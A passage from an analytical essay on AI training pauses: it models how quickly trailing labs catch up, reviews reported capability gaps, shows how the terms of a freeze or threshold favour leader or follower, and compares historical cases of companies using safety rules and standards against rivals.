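During a pause on training, B could still study, hire and build, as in the opening example, and also sign up customers. One option the AI Futures Project considers would require companies to spend all their computing power on serving outside customers. Its main worries about this option are that companies could generate training data in advance and that their engineers would keep making models cheaper to run.

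Studying A's products matters most for the capability gap. The gap stays fixed in the model only because the pause also forbids the follower to adopt the leader's advances, which a real ban on training might not do. If B stopped its own research but kept absorbing what A already knew, at the calibrated rate of 10.6 per cent of the gap a month, it would close 72 per cent of the gap in one year and 92 per cent in two, though never all of it. B might not be able to build much of that knowledge into its models until it could train again, so tests of those models during the pause would miss it.

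Data centres change the catch-up time instead. A can build them too, so B gains on A only if B's computing power grows faster, but the catch-up time falls even if both grow at the same rate. Chinese developers' computing power may not grow that fast. Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter, calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier AI and argues that democracies, which have much more of it, should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reported in November that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls, immature domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation. If B's research capacity grew at half A's rate, the calibrated catch-up time would start at 13.3 months instead of 12 and fall more slowly during a pause. A's American rivals don't face export controls,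 so A should expect them to add computing power faster.

The model leaves out distribution. During a pause, A cannot make B's current product obsolete by releasing a better one, so B has longer to sell it and to build the sales force and software around it. That could be worth a good deal to a company with many existing customers and a second-best model, even if the capability gap stayed the same.

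### How far behind the followers are

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index. On this index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses the same index for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It reports an average lag of four months from January to May 2026, up from the three months measured in October 2025.

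Their estimate of a four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on the index. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by an average of 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take nearly seven months. So even with a single index, the lag depends on how one converts points into time.

Government testers have found gaps of similar size. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put GLM-5.2's overall capabilities level with those of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model about six months older. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4, another Chinese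 model, lagged by about eight months.

Over a longer period the gap has narrowed. Epoch estimated in 2024 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by five to 22 months, depending on the task, as cited in *Beyond the Binary* (2026). By early 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the gap at less than a year. But the trend is not steady enough to project forward, since the cyber gap shrank between 2025 and 2026 while the gap on Epoch's index grew slightly. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber capability that two closed models made in April 2026.

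The gap also differs between skills. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had "all but erased" the American lead after it beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding. But The Decoder reported that in a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the leading American models completed 28.5. On a separate set of 41 exploit-writing tasks, the American models produced full exploits in 20 and Kimi K3 in none. The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible reason. CAISI based its overall cyber estimate for Kimi K3 on those 41 tasks alone and gave it a wide margin of error. Still, if the reason for a pause is the danger of cyberattacks, the relevant gap is the one in cyber skills, which a coding leaderboard could badly understate.

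Press reports often give the gap as a percentage of a test score, which is even harder to convert into time. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7 per cent apart. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3 per cent. These figures don't form a single trend. When models approach the maximum score on a test, a few percentage points can represent many months of work.

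It can be hard to tell which American company is leading. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, the best models of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored 159.4, 156.6, 156.2 and 155.1. These scores span about four points, or three to four months of progress at the average pace, and their margins of error all overlap. A company that seems to be trailing on one test may also look like the leader on another.

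All of these figures compare released models, so they miss any stronger system a company has not released. They also measure the lag behind a leader that is still improving. No frontier developer has paused for long enough to show how quickly the others would catch up, and a four-month lag could take four months or a year to close.

### The restart

When a pause ends, developers can use the chips they accumulated during it. The AI Futures Project calls this unused computing power "dry tinder" because it could allow a very fast takeoff once an agreement ends. If a leader pauses at the start of the group's 18-month scenario, when AI has just automated software engineering, the equations in *Agreements Have a Clock* give the following times.

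| Length of pause (months) | Time from restart to finish (months) | Total delay (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.0 | 0 |
| 12 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| 24 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| 36 | 3.6 | 21.6 |

A one-year pause delays completion by only about five months, and after a three-year pause the most dangerous stretch of development takes less than four months. Whether the result is safer depends on what the developers learned during the pause.

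Laboratories don't have to restart at full speed after a pause. Gan points out that because computing power quadruples in a year, a laboratory that begins a year late can keep to the original 18-month schedule with one eighth of its computing power instead of one half. It can use the rest for safety research or to serve customers. But a laboratory that expects its rival to use every available chip has the same reason to race as it had before the pause.

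The stored computing power also helps a leader that another developer has overtaken. In the calibrated model, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause passes the frozen leader after 12 months. The leader still finishes first, at month 39.6, even if it waits until month 36 to restart. The follower has nobody to copy after it takes the lead, and its own research is slow. Its temporary lead would then harm the leader only if that lead were valuable in itself, for example if the follower could use its better system for an attack before either side finished.

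That reassurance depends on the follower's small share of computing power. If a cheating follower started six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader, then by the same equations it would finish at about month 20, more than a year before the leader was due to restart.

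## How the terms of a limit decide who benefits

"A pause" can mean several different policies, and a developer that gains from one may lose from another. To compare them, suppose developer A is at 100 points on some capability scale and gains 5 a month, while developer B is at 80 and gains 4, and neither copies the other. A is four months ahead, and B would need five months to catch up if A stopped.

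### Freezes, caps, cuts and thresholds

A *freeze* stops both developers where they are. A *speed cap* sets one maximum speed for everyone, here 2 points a month. A *proportional cut* reduces each developer's speed by the same fraction, here one half. A *threshold*, here 100 points, forbids work that would take a system above that level, so it stops A at once but lets B continue until it reaches 100. After six months, the positions are as follows.

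| Terms | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 130 | 104 | 26 |
| Both halve their speed | 115 | 92 | 23 |
| Both keep to 2 points a month | 112 | 92 | 20 |
| Both freeze | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Threshold at 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

If B cared only about the gap, it would choose the threshold, which lets it catch up with A in five months. Its next choice would be a freeze or a speed cap, followed by the halving. Having no limit would be its last choice, because A is faster and would widen its lead by a point a month. A's order of preference is the reverse. If A has to accept some limit, it will want everyone to slow down by the same percentage, while B will want everyone to move at the same speed, and each can call its own version fair.

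A speed cap may not slow B. A cap of 4 points a month would leave B's speed unchanged and cut A's by a fifth, but the gap would stay at 20.

If the danger depends only on the most capable system, the freeze and the threshold are equally safe, since the best system is at 100 points under both. B would then need a reason other than safety to prefer the threshold, though it might have a respectable one, such as less disruption to useful work. Similarly, if A says it fears the next system, it would need some other reason to prefer a halving to a freeze, since the best system still improves by 15 points under a halving.

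These preferences also depend on who is moving faster. If A gained 4 points a month and B gained 5, A's lead after six months would be 14 points with no limit, 17 if both halved their speed and 20 if both froze. A faster-growing follower that asks for a complete freeze is therefore arguing against its own competitive interest, and the leader may be glad to agree. A threshold at 100 would still suit B, which would draw level in four months.

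### Standards that cost one developer more

A standard works less directly, through the cost of meeting it. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes how a firm can profit by making its competitors' work more expensive. Unlike in a price war, the firm doesn't have to lose money first or drive anyone out of business. One of the paper's examples is a compulsory product standard, which "may exclude rivals while being virtually costless to the predator".

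In their model, a dominant firm sets the price and many small rivals follow it. A rule that raises the rivals' marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit, makes them supply less, so the market price goes up. For a small change, and as long as the dominant firm's own output stays the same, the price rises by

m / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ)εₛ)).

Here m is the increase in the rivals' marginal cost and σ is the dominant firm's share of the market. When the price rises by 1 per cent, buyers cut their purchases by ε per cent and the rivals expand their supply by εₛ per cent. Suppose the dominant firm has 60 per cent of the market, ε is 0.5 and εₛ is 2.5. A rule that costs the rivals $3 a unit then raises the price by $2, and the dominant firm profits if the rule adds less than $2 to its own average cost.

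Many safety rules impose a fixed cost instead, such as an annual audit that costs the same however much a company sells. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs. A fixed cost doesn't make the next unit more expensive to supply, but it can force a small firm to close.

Suppose a large firm sells 10 million subscriptions a year, a small one sells 1 million, and both make $15 profit on each. A new audit costs each firm $20 million a year, which is $2 per subscription for the large firm and $20 for the small one. The small firm goes from earning $15 million a year to losing $5 million, so it closes.

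Even if all the smaller firm's customers move to the large firm, the large firm's profit falls from $150 million to $145 million, because the extra sales bring in less than the audit costs. The large firm comes out ahead only if it can then raise its price by more than about 45 cents without losing customers, which it may not be able to do if other strong competitors remain. A large company that supports an expensive audit could therefore be reducing its own profit, even though the audit hurts its smaller rival far more.

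Salop and Scheffman also found that when newcomers cannot easily enter an industry, a rule that raises every firm's costs equally can increase the industry's total profits, because prices may rise by more than average costs. Unanimous support from developers is therefore poor evidence that a rule is good for their customers.

A dominant firm can use expensive requirements to burden smaller ones. A trailing developer can use the same method against a leader, because the company with the best model is not always the largest. A very large company with the third-best model could easily afford an audit that would strain a smaller company with the best one.

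A rule can also restrict the feature that puts the leader ahead. Suppose A's system can work unsupervised for eight hours and B's for two, and customers pay $30 for A's and $20 for B's because of that difference. A rule that requires a person to approve the work every two hours changes nothing for B. A can no longer sell the extra six hours, so its price falls towards $20, even if both companies spend the same on compliance. The rule may still be sensible, since long unsupervised work could be what makes the system dangerous.

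### Bootleggers and Baptists

Rules like these often attract supporters who want them for different reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle named this pattern in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), after two groups that supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because they shut down the legal competition for a day. Yandle had joined the government expecting to teach regulators to avoid needless costs, and was surprised to find that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed.

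The Baptists give politicians a public reason to act, and the bootleggers put some of their expected profits into politics. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle added that bootleggers can rely on Baptists to monitor enforcement. He observed that bootleggers usually care more about the details of a rule than about its principle. They would back a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but not a ban on drinking it, which would take away their customers.

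Yandle's best illustration is the American Clean Air Act of 1977, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, expensive equipment for cleaning its smoke, even if the plant burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated. So did eastern producers of high-sulphur coal, because cleaner western coal had lost its main selling point. A limit on emissions would have served the same purpose and let each plant choose the cheapest way to meet it, but it would not have helped eastern coal producers.

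*Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), by another economist with long experience in government, found that the pattern still held, although the moral arguments that win vary from one administration to the next. Both economists draw on cases they knew well, so their evidence shows that such alliances occur but not how often rules pass without one. The theory is also harder to apply when one party plays both roles. Yandle saw this in the debate over the Kyoto climate agreement of 1997, where companies and farm groups that stood to profit made the environmental case themselves. An AI developer that warns of danger and would gain from the remedy also plays both roles, so the details of its proposal are more informative than its warning.

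### The warhead proposals of 1970

At the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in Vienna in April 1970, the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a ban on multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), on terms that the other would not accept. MIRVs let one missile carry several nuclear warheads and send each to a different target.

The United States was well ahead in testing MIRVs. According to the historian Stephan Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, it began tests in August 1968, had flown seven on its Minuteman missiles by June 1969 and had scheduled 21 more for the following year. The Soviet Union did not start its own tests until 1973. Citing a memorandum of 23 April 1970 from Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, Kieninger gives the terms of the two proposals as follows.

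| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Ban | Allow |
| Production | Allow | Ban |
| Deployment | Ban | Ban |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |

The American terms would have stopped the Soviet Union from developing MIRVs, which the United States had nearly finished testing. The United States could have continued to make MIRVs and stored them for use after the agreement ended. Under the Soviet terms, the United States could not have produced the weapons it had tested, while Soviet engineers could have run tests until they knew as much as the Americans.

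American officials understood this before the talks began. In *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, a secret State Department memorandum of 13 March, Ronald Spiers (1970) wrote that the United States "could forego further tests and still deploy" MIRVs. He thought the Soviets might refuse a ban that prevented them from catching up. He also warned that nobody could verify a ban on deployment alone without very intrusive inspections of the missiles, which the Soviets would almost certainly reject. Verification would have to rely on detecting flight tests, which the Soviet proposal later allowed.

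Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger did not want a MIRV ban on any terms but had to satisfy Congress, where the Senate had voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging an immediate halt to deploying new strategic weapons. In his account, they added on-site inspections and left production out of the ban to make sure that the Soviets would refuse. *National Security Decision Memorandum 49*, an administration directive of March 1970 published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, had ordered four options for the talks, and only one of them banned MIRVs.

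A ban on deployment raised a real verification problem, so the inspections were not an obvious pretext. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also objected that a halt to testing meant trusting an unpredictable adversary, and the Defense Department disagreed with Spiers about how far Soviet testing had gone. But an official advisory committee under John McCloy told Nixon that American intelligence could monitor a MIRV ban without inspectors on Soviet soil. Arms Control Wonk (2016), a specialist blog, concludes that the decisive motive was to keep "freedom of action". The evidence about Soviet motives is thinner because Kieninger works from American sources. The Soviet wish to catch up is inferred from the terms and from what American officials expected.

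Spiers thought that a ban would have served the United States even though it was ahead. The largest Soviet missile could carry seven times the payload of an American Minuteman, so it could hold many more warheads. He predicted that without limits the United States would pull ahead in the early 1970s, but that by the end of the decade the Soviet Union could have 3,300 warheads accurate enough to destroy protected targets such as missile silos. A leader whose rival is advancing faster should want a freeze while it is still ahead.

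The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974. By the spring of 1973 the danger was plain to Kissinger, and a memorandum to Nixon, Kissinger's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1973), set out three ways to limit them:

| Option | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze all MIRVs | Gets none | Stops all its MIRVs and gives up its planned Trident submarine missile |
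| Ban MIRVs on heavy land-based missiles | Puts them on an equal number of light ones | The same |
| Freeze MIRVs on land-based missiles | Gets none on land but keeps more missiles | Keeps its advantage in MIRVs, and Trident |

All three could have been described to the public as limits on MIRVs. The memorandum's first choice was the freeze on land-based missiles, the best of the three for the United States, and its fallback was equal numbers on light missiles.

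### The clauses that shift the most advantage

A small change to a threshold can matter more than the choice between a freeze and a cut. Suppose each developer in the original example, where A gains 5 points a month and B gains 4, may keep its existing system but may not build beyond the threshold. The results after six months are as follows.

| Threshold | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
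| 90 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 110 | 110 | 104 | 6 |
| 120 | 120 | 104 | 16 |
| 130 | 130 | 104 | 26 |

B does best with a threshold at A's current level or just above it, roughly where the 2023 pause letter set its limit by naming GPT-4. At 104, B would catch up with A without stopping during the six months. A would prefer a threshold far above its own system or, if it must accept a strict one, a threshold low enough to stop B too. A seemingly technical argument over whether the dangerous level is 90 or 100 therefore decides, in this example, whether A keeps half its advantage or none of it.

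The start date can reverse the result. If the threshold at 100 takes effect three months after the signing, A will have reached 115 and B 92. A keeps its system and B has to stop at 100, so the rule leaves a gap of 15 points instead of erasing it. With a delay of six months, both developers are above 100 when the rule begins, and it freezes a gap of 26 points. The MIRV talks had a similar deadline. The United States finished its tests in the summer of 1970, after which, Kieninger writes, the Soviet Union could no longer accept a ban on testing, which would have restrained only the Soviet side.

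A *baseline* is the level from which a cut or freeze is measured. If an agreement requires A and B each to halve their own speed, A moves at 2.5 points a month and B at 2. If it instead limits each to half the industry's average speed, both move at 2.25. Their combined progress is the same, but the gap after six months is 20 points instead of 23.

Who benefits from a freeze also depends on what it counts. The SALT agreement of 1972 froze missile forces at roughly their existing levels, which left the United States with 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union with 1,618, according to a US Defense Department history. The Soviets had the advantage by that count, and *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes, includes the complaint that they could catch up in MIRVs (missiles with several independently targeted warheads) while the United States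 could not catch up in missiles. But the agreement did not limit warheads. Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, calculated that American missiles on land and at sea carried about 5,900 warheads, compared with 3,700 on Soviet missiles.

Exemptions usually favour whoever is already doing the exempted work. Yandle sees *grandfather clauses*, which excuse existing plants from rules that new ones must meet, as a sign that bootleggers were involved. An AI freeze might similarly exempt training runs that have already begun. If A has a run under way that will add 10 points and B has none, the gap grows from 20 to 30 during the freeze. If the freeze instead exempts work that makes models cheaper to run, and B gains 1 point a month from that work while A gains nothing, the gap shrinks to 14.

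The length of an agreement has little effect on the gap under a freeze but a large effect under a threshold. With the threshold at 100, B is still 8 points behind after three months and draws level after five. Further months don't improve B's position, but they delay the point at which A starts to pull away again by a point a month. Even if B's interest is purely competitive, it will therefore want the threshold to last as long as A is faster. In June 1972 Kissinger assured the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the American lead in warheads would last throughout the five-year SALT agreement, even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs. The Soviets deployed them about two years later, as the agreement allowed.

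A limit that doesn't cover every developer can harm even the trailing developer that asked for it. Suppose a third developer, C, is at 60 points and gains 6 a month. With no limit, C would be at 96 after six months, still behind B at 104. If A and B freeze without C, C still reaches 96, but B stays at 80. A keeps first place by 4 points, and B drops to third. B may therefore have more reason than A to insist that C join.

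A rule can also divide companies by the work they do. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general developer that builds an AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for example for medical use. They share the revenue, and a regulator may set a minimum level of safety for either or both. To see how much depends on that choice, suppose in a simple version of the model that each company's revenue equals the safety level of the finished product, and each pays the square of the safety it adds.

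| Minimum safety | Final safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 for the specialist's product only | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1 for the general developer's system, 2 for the finished product | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without a rule, each company adds half a point of safety. When the rule covers only the specialist, the general developer stops spending on safety because the specialist must make up the difference. The product becomes less safe than with no rule, and the general developer earns more.

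When the rule sets a high enough level for both companies, both earn more and the product is twice as safe. Each had been spending too little on safety because its partner received half the benefit, and under the rule each can count on the other to do its part. This version fixes the revenue split at one half, whereas in the full model the companies can bargain over it. Laufer and colleagues find that weak rules for specialists alone can backfire in a wide range of settings. A general developer that asks for safety rules on "uses, not models" may sincerely believe that the uses are where the harm occurs, but it is also asking for the version most likely to make someone else pay for safety.

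## Companies that used safety rules and standards against rivals

The theory of raising rivals' costs predicts that companies will sometimes support a safety rule because it hurts their competitors. Five disputes between the 1880s and the 1980s, all involving a real danger, left enough letters, testimony and internal documents to compare that prediction with what companies did.

### Edison and the voltage limits

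Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882 and sold direct current at about 110 volts. George Westinghouse began selling alternating current in 1886. By the end of 1887 Edison's company had 121 stations to Westinghouse's 68, but Westinghouse had built or started nearly all of his in little more than a year.

Westinghouse's system could deliver electricity farther than Edison's. A wire loses power in proportion to the square of the current, so sending the same power at ten times the voltage, with a tenth of the current, cuts the loss in a given wire to a hundredth. Westinghouse sent electricity along the streets at about 1,000 volts and used transformers to lower the voltage before it entered a building. Transformers don't work on direct current, which Edison used, so his stations needed thick copper cables and could serve customers only within about a mile.

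In June 1888 Harold Brown, an electrical engineer, wrote to the *New York Evening Post* proposing that the law limit alternating current to 300 volts. At that voltage Westinghouse would have needed about 11 times as much copper to carry the same power with the same loss. The limit would not have affected Edison's system. Edison let Brown use his laboratory for experiments that killed dogs with alternating current. In November 1889 Edison went further, writing in the *North American Review*, "My personal desire would be to prohibit entirely the use of alternating currents."

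High-voltage wires were an obvious danger in Manhattan. Companies had strung them overhead among telegraph lines, often with poor insulation, and in October 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died in the wires above a crowded street. But many of the dangerous wires supplied arc lamps for street lighting, and some of those lamps ran on direct current at thousands of volts. A 300-volt limit on alternating current alone would have left the direct-current wires up. Burying and insulating the wires would have reduced the danger from both types of current, and New York was already trying to make the companies do it.

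The evidence about Edison's motives is mixed. In November 1886, well before the public campaign, he wrote to a colleague that Westinghouse "will kill a customer within six months" of installing a system of any size. The letter was private, so he probably believed it. However, he later recommended Westinghouse's machines to New York State as the best equipment for executing criminals, which suggests that he also wanted to hurt a competitor. Letters stolen from Brown's office and published in the *New York Sun* in August 1889 showed that Brown, who had presented himself as an independent citizen, was working with Edison's company and with Thomson-Houston, another of Westinghouse's competitors.

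Edison's campaign against alternating current failed. He testified for a voltage limit in Virginia in 1890, but the bill did not pass. Two years later his company merged with Thomson-Houston to form General Electric, which sold alternating-current equipment.

### A boiler code and a planted question

McDonnell & Miller, which made safety devices for boilers, needed only one letter from an engineering society to use a safety standard against a rival, whereas Edison had needed legislators to agree with him. The US Supreme Court described the facts in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982).

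A low-water fuel cutoff stops the fuel to a heating boiler when the water drops so low that the boiler could overheat or explode. M&M had dominated the market for decades with a cutoff that used a floating bulb. In the mid-1960s a small company, Hydrolevel, brought out one that used a fixed probe. Surges in the boiling water could briefly uncover the probe while the boiler was still safe, so Hydrolevel added a short time delay to avoid needless shutdowns. In early 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, an important M&M customer, switched to the probe.

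The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published the boiler code, which 46 states had adopted. An M&M vice president, John James, was vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the part on cutoffs. James and other M&M officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and planned an inquiry asking whether a cutoff with a time delay complied with the code. James and Hardin helped draft the inquiry to get a negative answer. Another M&M vice president signed it, and ASME's staff forwarded it to Hardin, as usual. Hardin treated his reply as "unofficial", which let him write it without consulting the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it and sent it on the society's stationery.

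Hardin warned in his reply that a delay left "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above the dangerous level. That would be true of a probe placed exactly at the lowest safe level, but the appeals court pointed out that a probe placed high enough could allow for the delay and still cut off the fuel in time. M&M told its salesmen to inform customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

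Hydrolevel complained, and in June 1972 the full committee answered that the code did not prohibit time delays, but customers stayed wary. ASME investigated in 1974, after the *Wall Street Journal* wrote about the affair, and concluded that its officials had acted properly. It didn't discover that James had helped write the question, which became known only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 1975. Hydrolevel sued within months, but before the trial it sold everything it owned except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

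In a November 1973 memorandum, an M&M executive recommended keeping James because he was good at persuading the committees that wrote the codes to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products". The executive called this a planned strategy and credited it with helping M&M win more than 70 per cent of the market.

M&M settled for $725,000, and Hardin's employer, an insurance company with the same parent as M&M, settled for $75,000. ASME went to trial and lost. The initial judgment was more than $7 million, which the appeals court found excessive. The Supreme Court upheld ASME's liability six to three. The majority reasoned that ASME lent its officials its reputation and was best placed to stop them from misusing it. If ASME were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would have a reason to avoid finding out what its officials did. Afterward, ASME began publishing its answers to technical inquiries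 so that other engineers could spot bad ones.

The majority added that it was not ruling on good-faith interpretations reasonably supported by health or safety concerns. If Hardin had honestly misjudged where the probe would sit, Hydrolevel might have lost just as many customers but had a much weaker case.

### A packed vote on plastic pipe

Six years later, in the Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the manufacturers had a much better safety argument. Allied Tube was the largest American producer of steel conduit, the tubing that holds electrical wires in buildings. Indian Head made plastic conduit through its subsidiary Carlon and wanted the National Electrical Code to permit it. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes the code, and many state and local governments adopt it as law.

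Steelmakers argued that plastic conduit could burn and give off toxic fumes, especially in a high-rise fire. The lower courts found that there was scientific evidence of a hazard. The code panel had first rejected the plastic but nevertheless approved it in December 1979, so Carlon needed only a simple majority at the association's annual meeting in May 1980.

Anyone who had been a member for 30 days could vote. Allied recruited 155 new members, including employees, sales agents and the wife of a sales director, according to the transcript of the Supreme Court argument. Other steel companies' recruits brought the total to 230 votes. The steel companies spent more than $100,000 on membership fees and expenses, according to a case summary by Casebriefs, a site for law students. Members rejected the plastic by 394 votes to 390. Without the 230 recruits, they would have approved it by 390 to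 164.

Carlon appealed to the association's board, which replied that the steel companies had got around the rules without breaking them. A jury later awarded Carlon $3.8 million, which antitrust law would triple to $11.4 million. The *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae* records that the jury found Allied had "subverted" the association's way of reaching consensus.

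Allied's lawyer told the Supreme Court that the process had worked, if untidily, because the packed vote had given the association time to take the fire risk more seriously. The association's directors cited doubts about safety when they refused Carlon a temporary amendment, and in 1984 the association allowed the plastic only in buildings of up to three storeys. Some of the steelmakers' alarm was therefore justified, but they had voted to keep the plastic out of every building, including low ones.

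Justice Antonin Scalia asked what would happen if competitors who believed the product was unsafe simply argued their case well. Carlon's lawyer said he had no objection to that, even if commercial interest motivated them, and agreed that they could publish a pamphlet together. Carlon objected to the way the companies had bought the vote. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had also said that giving a standards body accurate information about a competitor's safety problems would generally be lawful.

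### What lobbying the law protects

Allied's main defence was that it had been lobbying. It argued that influencing the code was a way of influencing legislation, since so many governments copied the code into law. It relied on the Supreme Court's decision in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.* (1961), which gives companies wide freedom to seek laws that hurt their competitors.

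In that case, 41 Pennsylvania truck operators and their trade association had sued 24 railroads. The railroads had hired a public relations firm to campaign for stricter limits on truck weights and higher taxes on heavy trucks, arguing that the trucks damaged roads and endangered drivers. The firm also made material the railroads had paid for look like the spontaneous opinion of independent people and civic groups. The governor of Pennsylvania vetoed a bill that would have allowed heavier loads, and the truckers blamed the campaign.

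The trial judge found that the railroads' only purpose was to destroy the truckers as competitors. The Supreme Court accepted that finding but ruled for the railroads. It held that the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, does not forbid people to join together to ask for a law, even one that would restrict competition, and that their right to inform the government does not depend on their intentions. The Court also reasoned that people who hope to profit from a law supply much of the information that governments need. If a court silenced everyone with a financial interest, legislators might not learn about hazards such as dangerous trucks.

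In Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, the Supreme Court called the railroads' deception in their campaign against truckers reprehensible but irrelevant to antitrust law. The truckers had used similar methods. Pennsylvania later passed a law allowing heavier trucks.

The Court left an exception for a campaign that is "a mere sham", meaning that its organisers pretend to seek government action while really aiming to interfere directly with a competitor's business. Exaggerating a danger for profit is not enough to meet that definition. The railroads wanted the laws they asked for, so their effort was genuine, whatever they thought of road safety. In a 1972 case between trucking companies, the Supreme Court applied the exception to allegations that one group had opposed its rivals' licence applications through hearings, rehearings and appeals, regardless of the merits,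 to keep the rivals from getting a fair hearing.

The Supreme Court ruled against Allied by seven votes to two. It held that the fire association, a private body of companies with commercial reasons to exclude a product, was not a legislature even though legislatures copied its code. People expect partisanship in open politics, but a private standard is useful only if safeguards prevent companies with a stake in the result from controlling it. Allied had followed the association's rules literally, but the Court rejected this as a defence because an association could otherwise make an abuse lawful by adopting weak rules.

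The distinction also governed the damages. Carlon sought compensation only for sales it lost in places where its conduit was legal but customers and inspectors followed the code anyway, not for sales it lost because governments had made the code law. The Court's ruling concerned the harm Carlon claimed, which came from the standard's own influence on the market.

If a company's conduct isn't protected as lobbying, a court usually still applies the "rule of reason" before finding it liable, weighing the arrangement's harm to competition against its benefits. Standards often benefit buyers, for example by assuring them that a boiler is safe. The lobbying protection generally covers AI developers who ask a legislature to impose a pause, but not those who privately agree on one.

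The rulings give motive less weight than critics of restraint proposals usually do. The railroads could legally lobby against trucks purely out of self-interest, but the steelmakers could not pack a private standards group's vote, even though they believed plastic was dangerous. Edison's campaign for voltage limits would also count as lobbying under the 1961 ruling, including the part in which Brown posed as independent.

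### An agreement to go slowly on pollution

In January 1969 the US government accused the car industry of holding back pollution controls by private agreement, without the votes and published rules of a standards body.

Smog became a serious problem in Los Angeles in the 1940s, and by the 1950s researchers had identified car exhaust as a major cause, according to Ate Up With Motor's *Before the Muskie Act*. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* attributed about 60 per cent of American air pollution to exhaust fumes. The Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that since 1953 they had conspired to eliminate competition in developing, making and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents on them.

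This restraint was the opposite of an AI pause, because the companies were allegedly slowing work that would make their products safer. All of them could gain, and none was trying to catch up with another. Pollution controls cost money, and buyers had little reason to pay extra for cleaner air that everyone would breathe. Each company also had reason to fear that a competitor would develop a good device, because regulators could then require it on every car.

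The carmakers had signed a cross-licensing agreement in 1955, under which they shared patents on pollution controls. Sharing can spread an invention quickly, but it can also remove the reason to invent. Suppose a device costs $20 million to develop and would earn its inventor $30 million in royalties from the other carmakers. The inventor makes $10 million if it can charge royalties but loses $20 million if it has to share the device free, so it may prefer to wait for another company to do the work. Sharing took away the carmakers' reward for racing to develop pollution controls, whereas in Gan's model of AI laboratories, immediate publication makes everyone safer because it takes away the reward for racing to build dangerous systems.

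The government alleged that the companies had agreed on when to introduce devices and had told officials that an earlier date was technologically impossible. According to Time's account of the suit, the companies changed course when outside firms produced devices. If so, the outside firms gave regulators evidence they needed from people who had not joined the agreement.

The companies had a credible defense because, as Time noted, the federal government had encouraged them to cooperate on pollution controls. When engineers from different companies work on a shared problem, it can be hard for outsiders to tell whether they are speeding up the solution or making sure that no company gets ahead.

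No court decided which it was, because the companies settled after eight months of negotiation through a consent decree, an agreement that a court enforces without a trial. The Department of Justice's *Modified Final Judgment* dates the final judgment to 29 October 1969. The decree barred the companies from sharing confidential information on emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). By accepting the second ban, they gave up part of the freedom companies ordinarily have to approach the government together.

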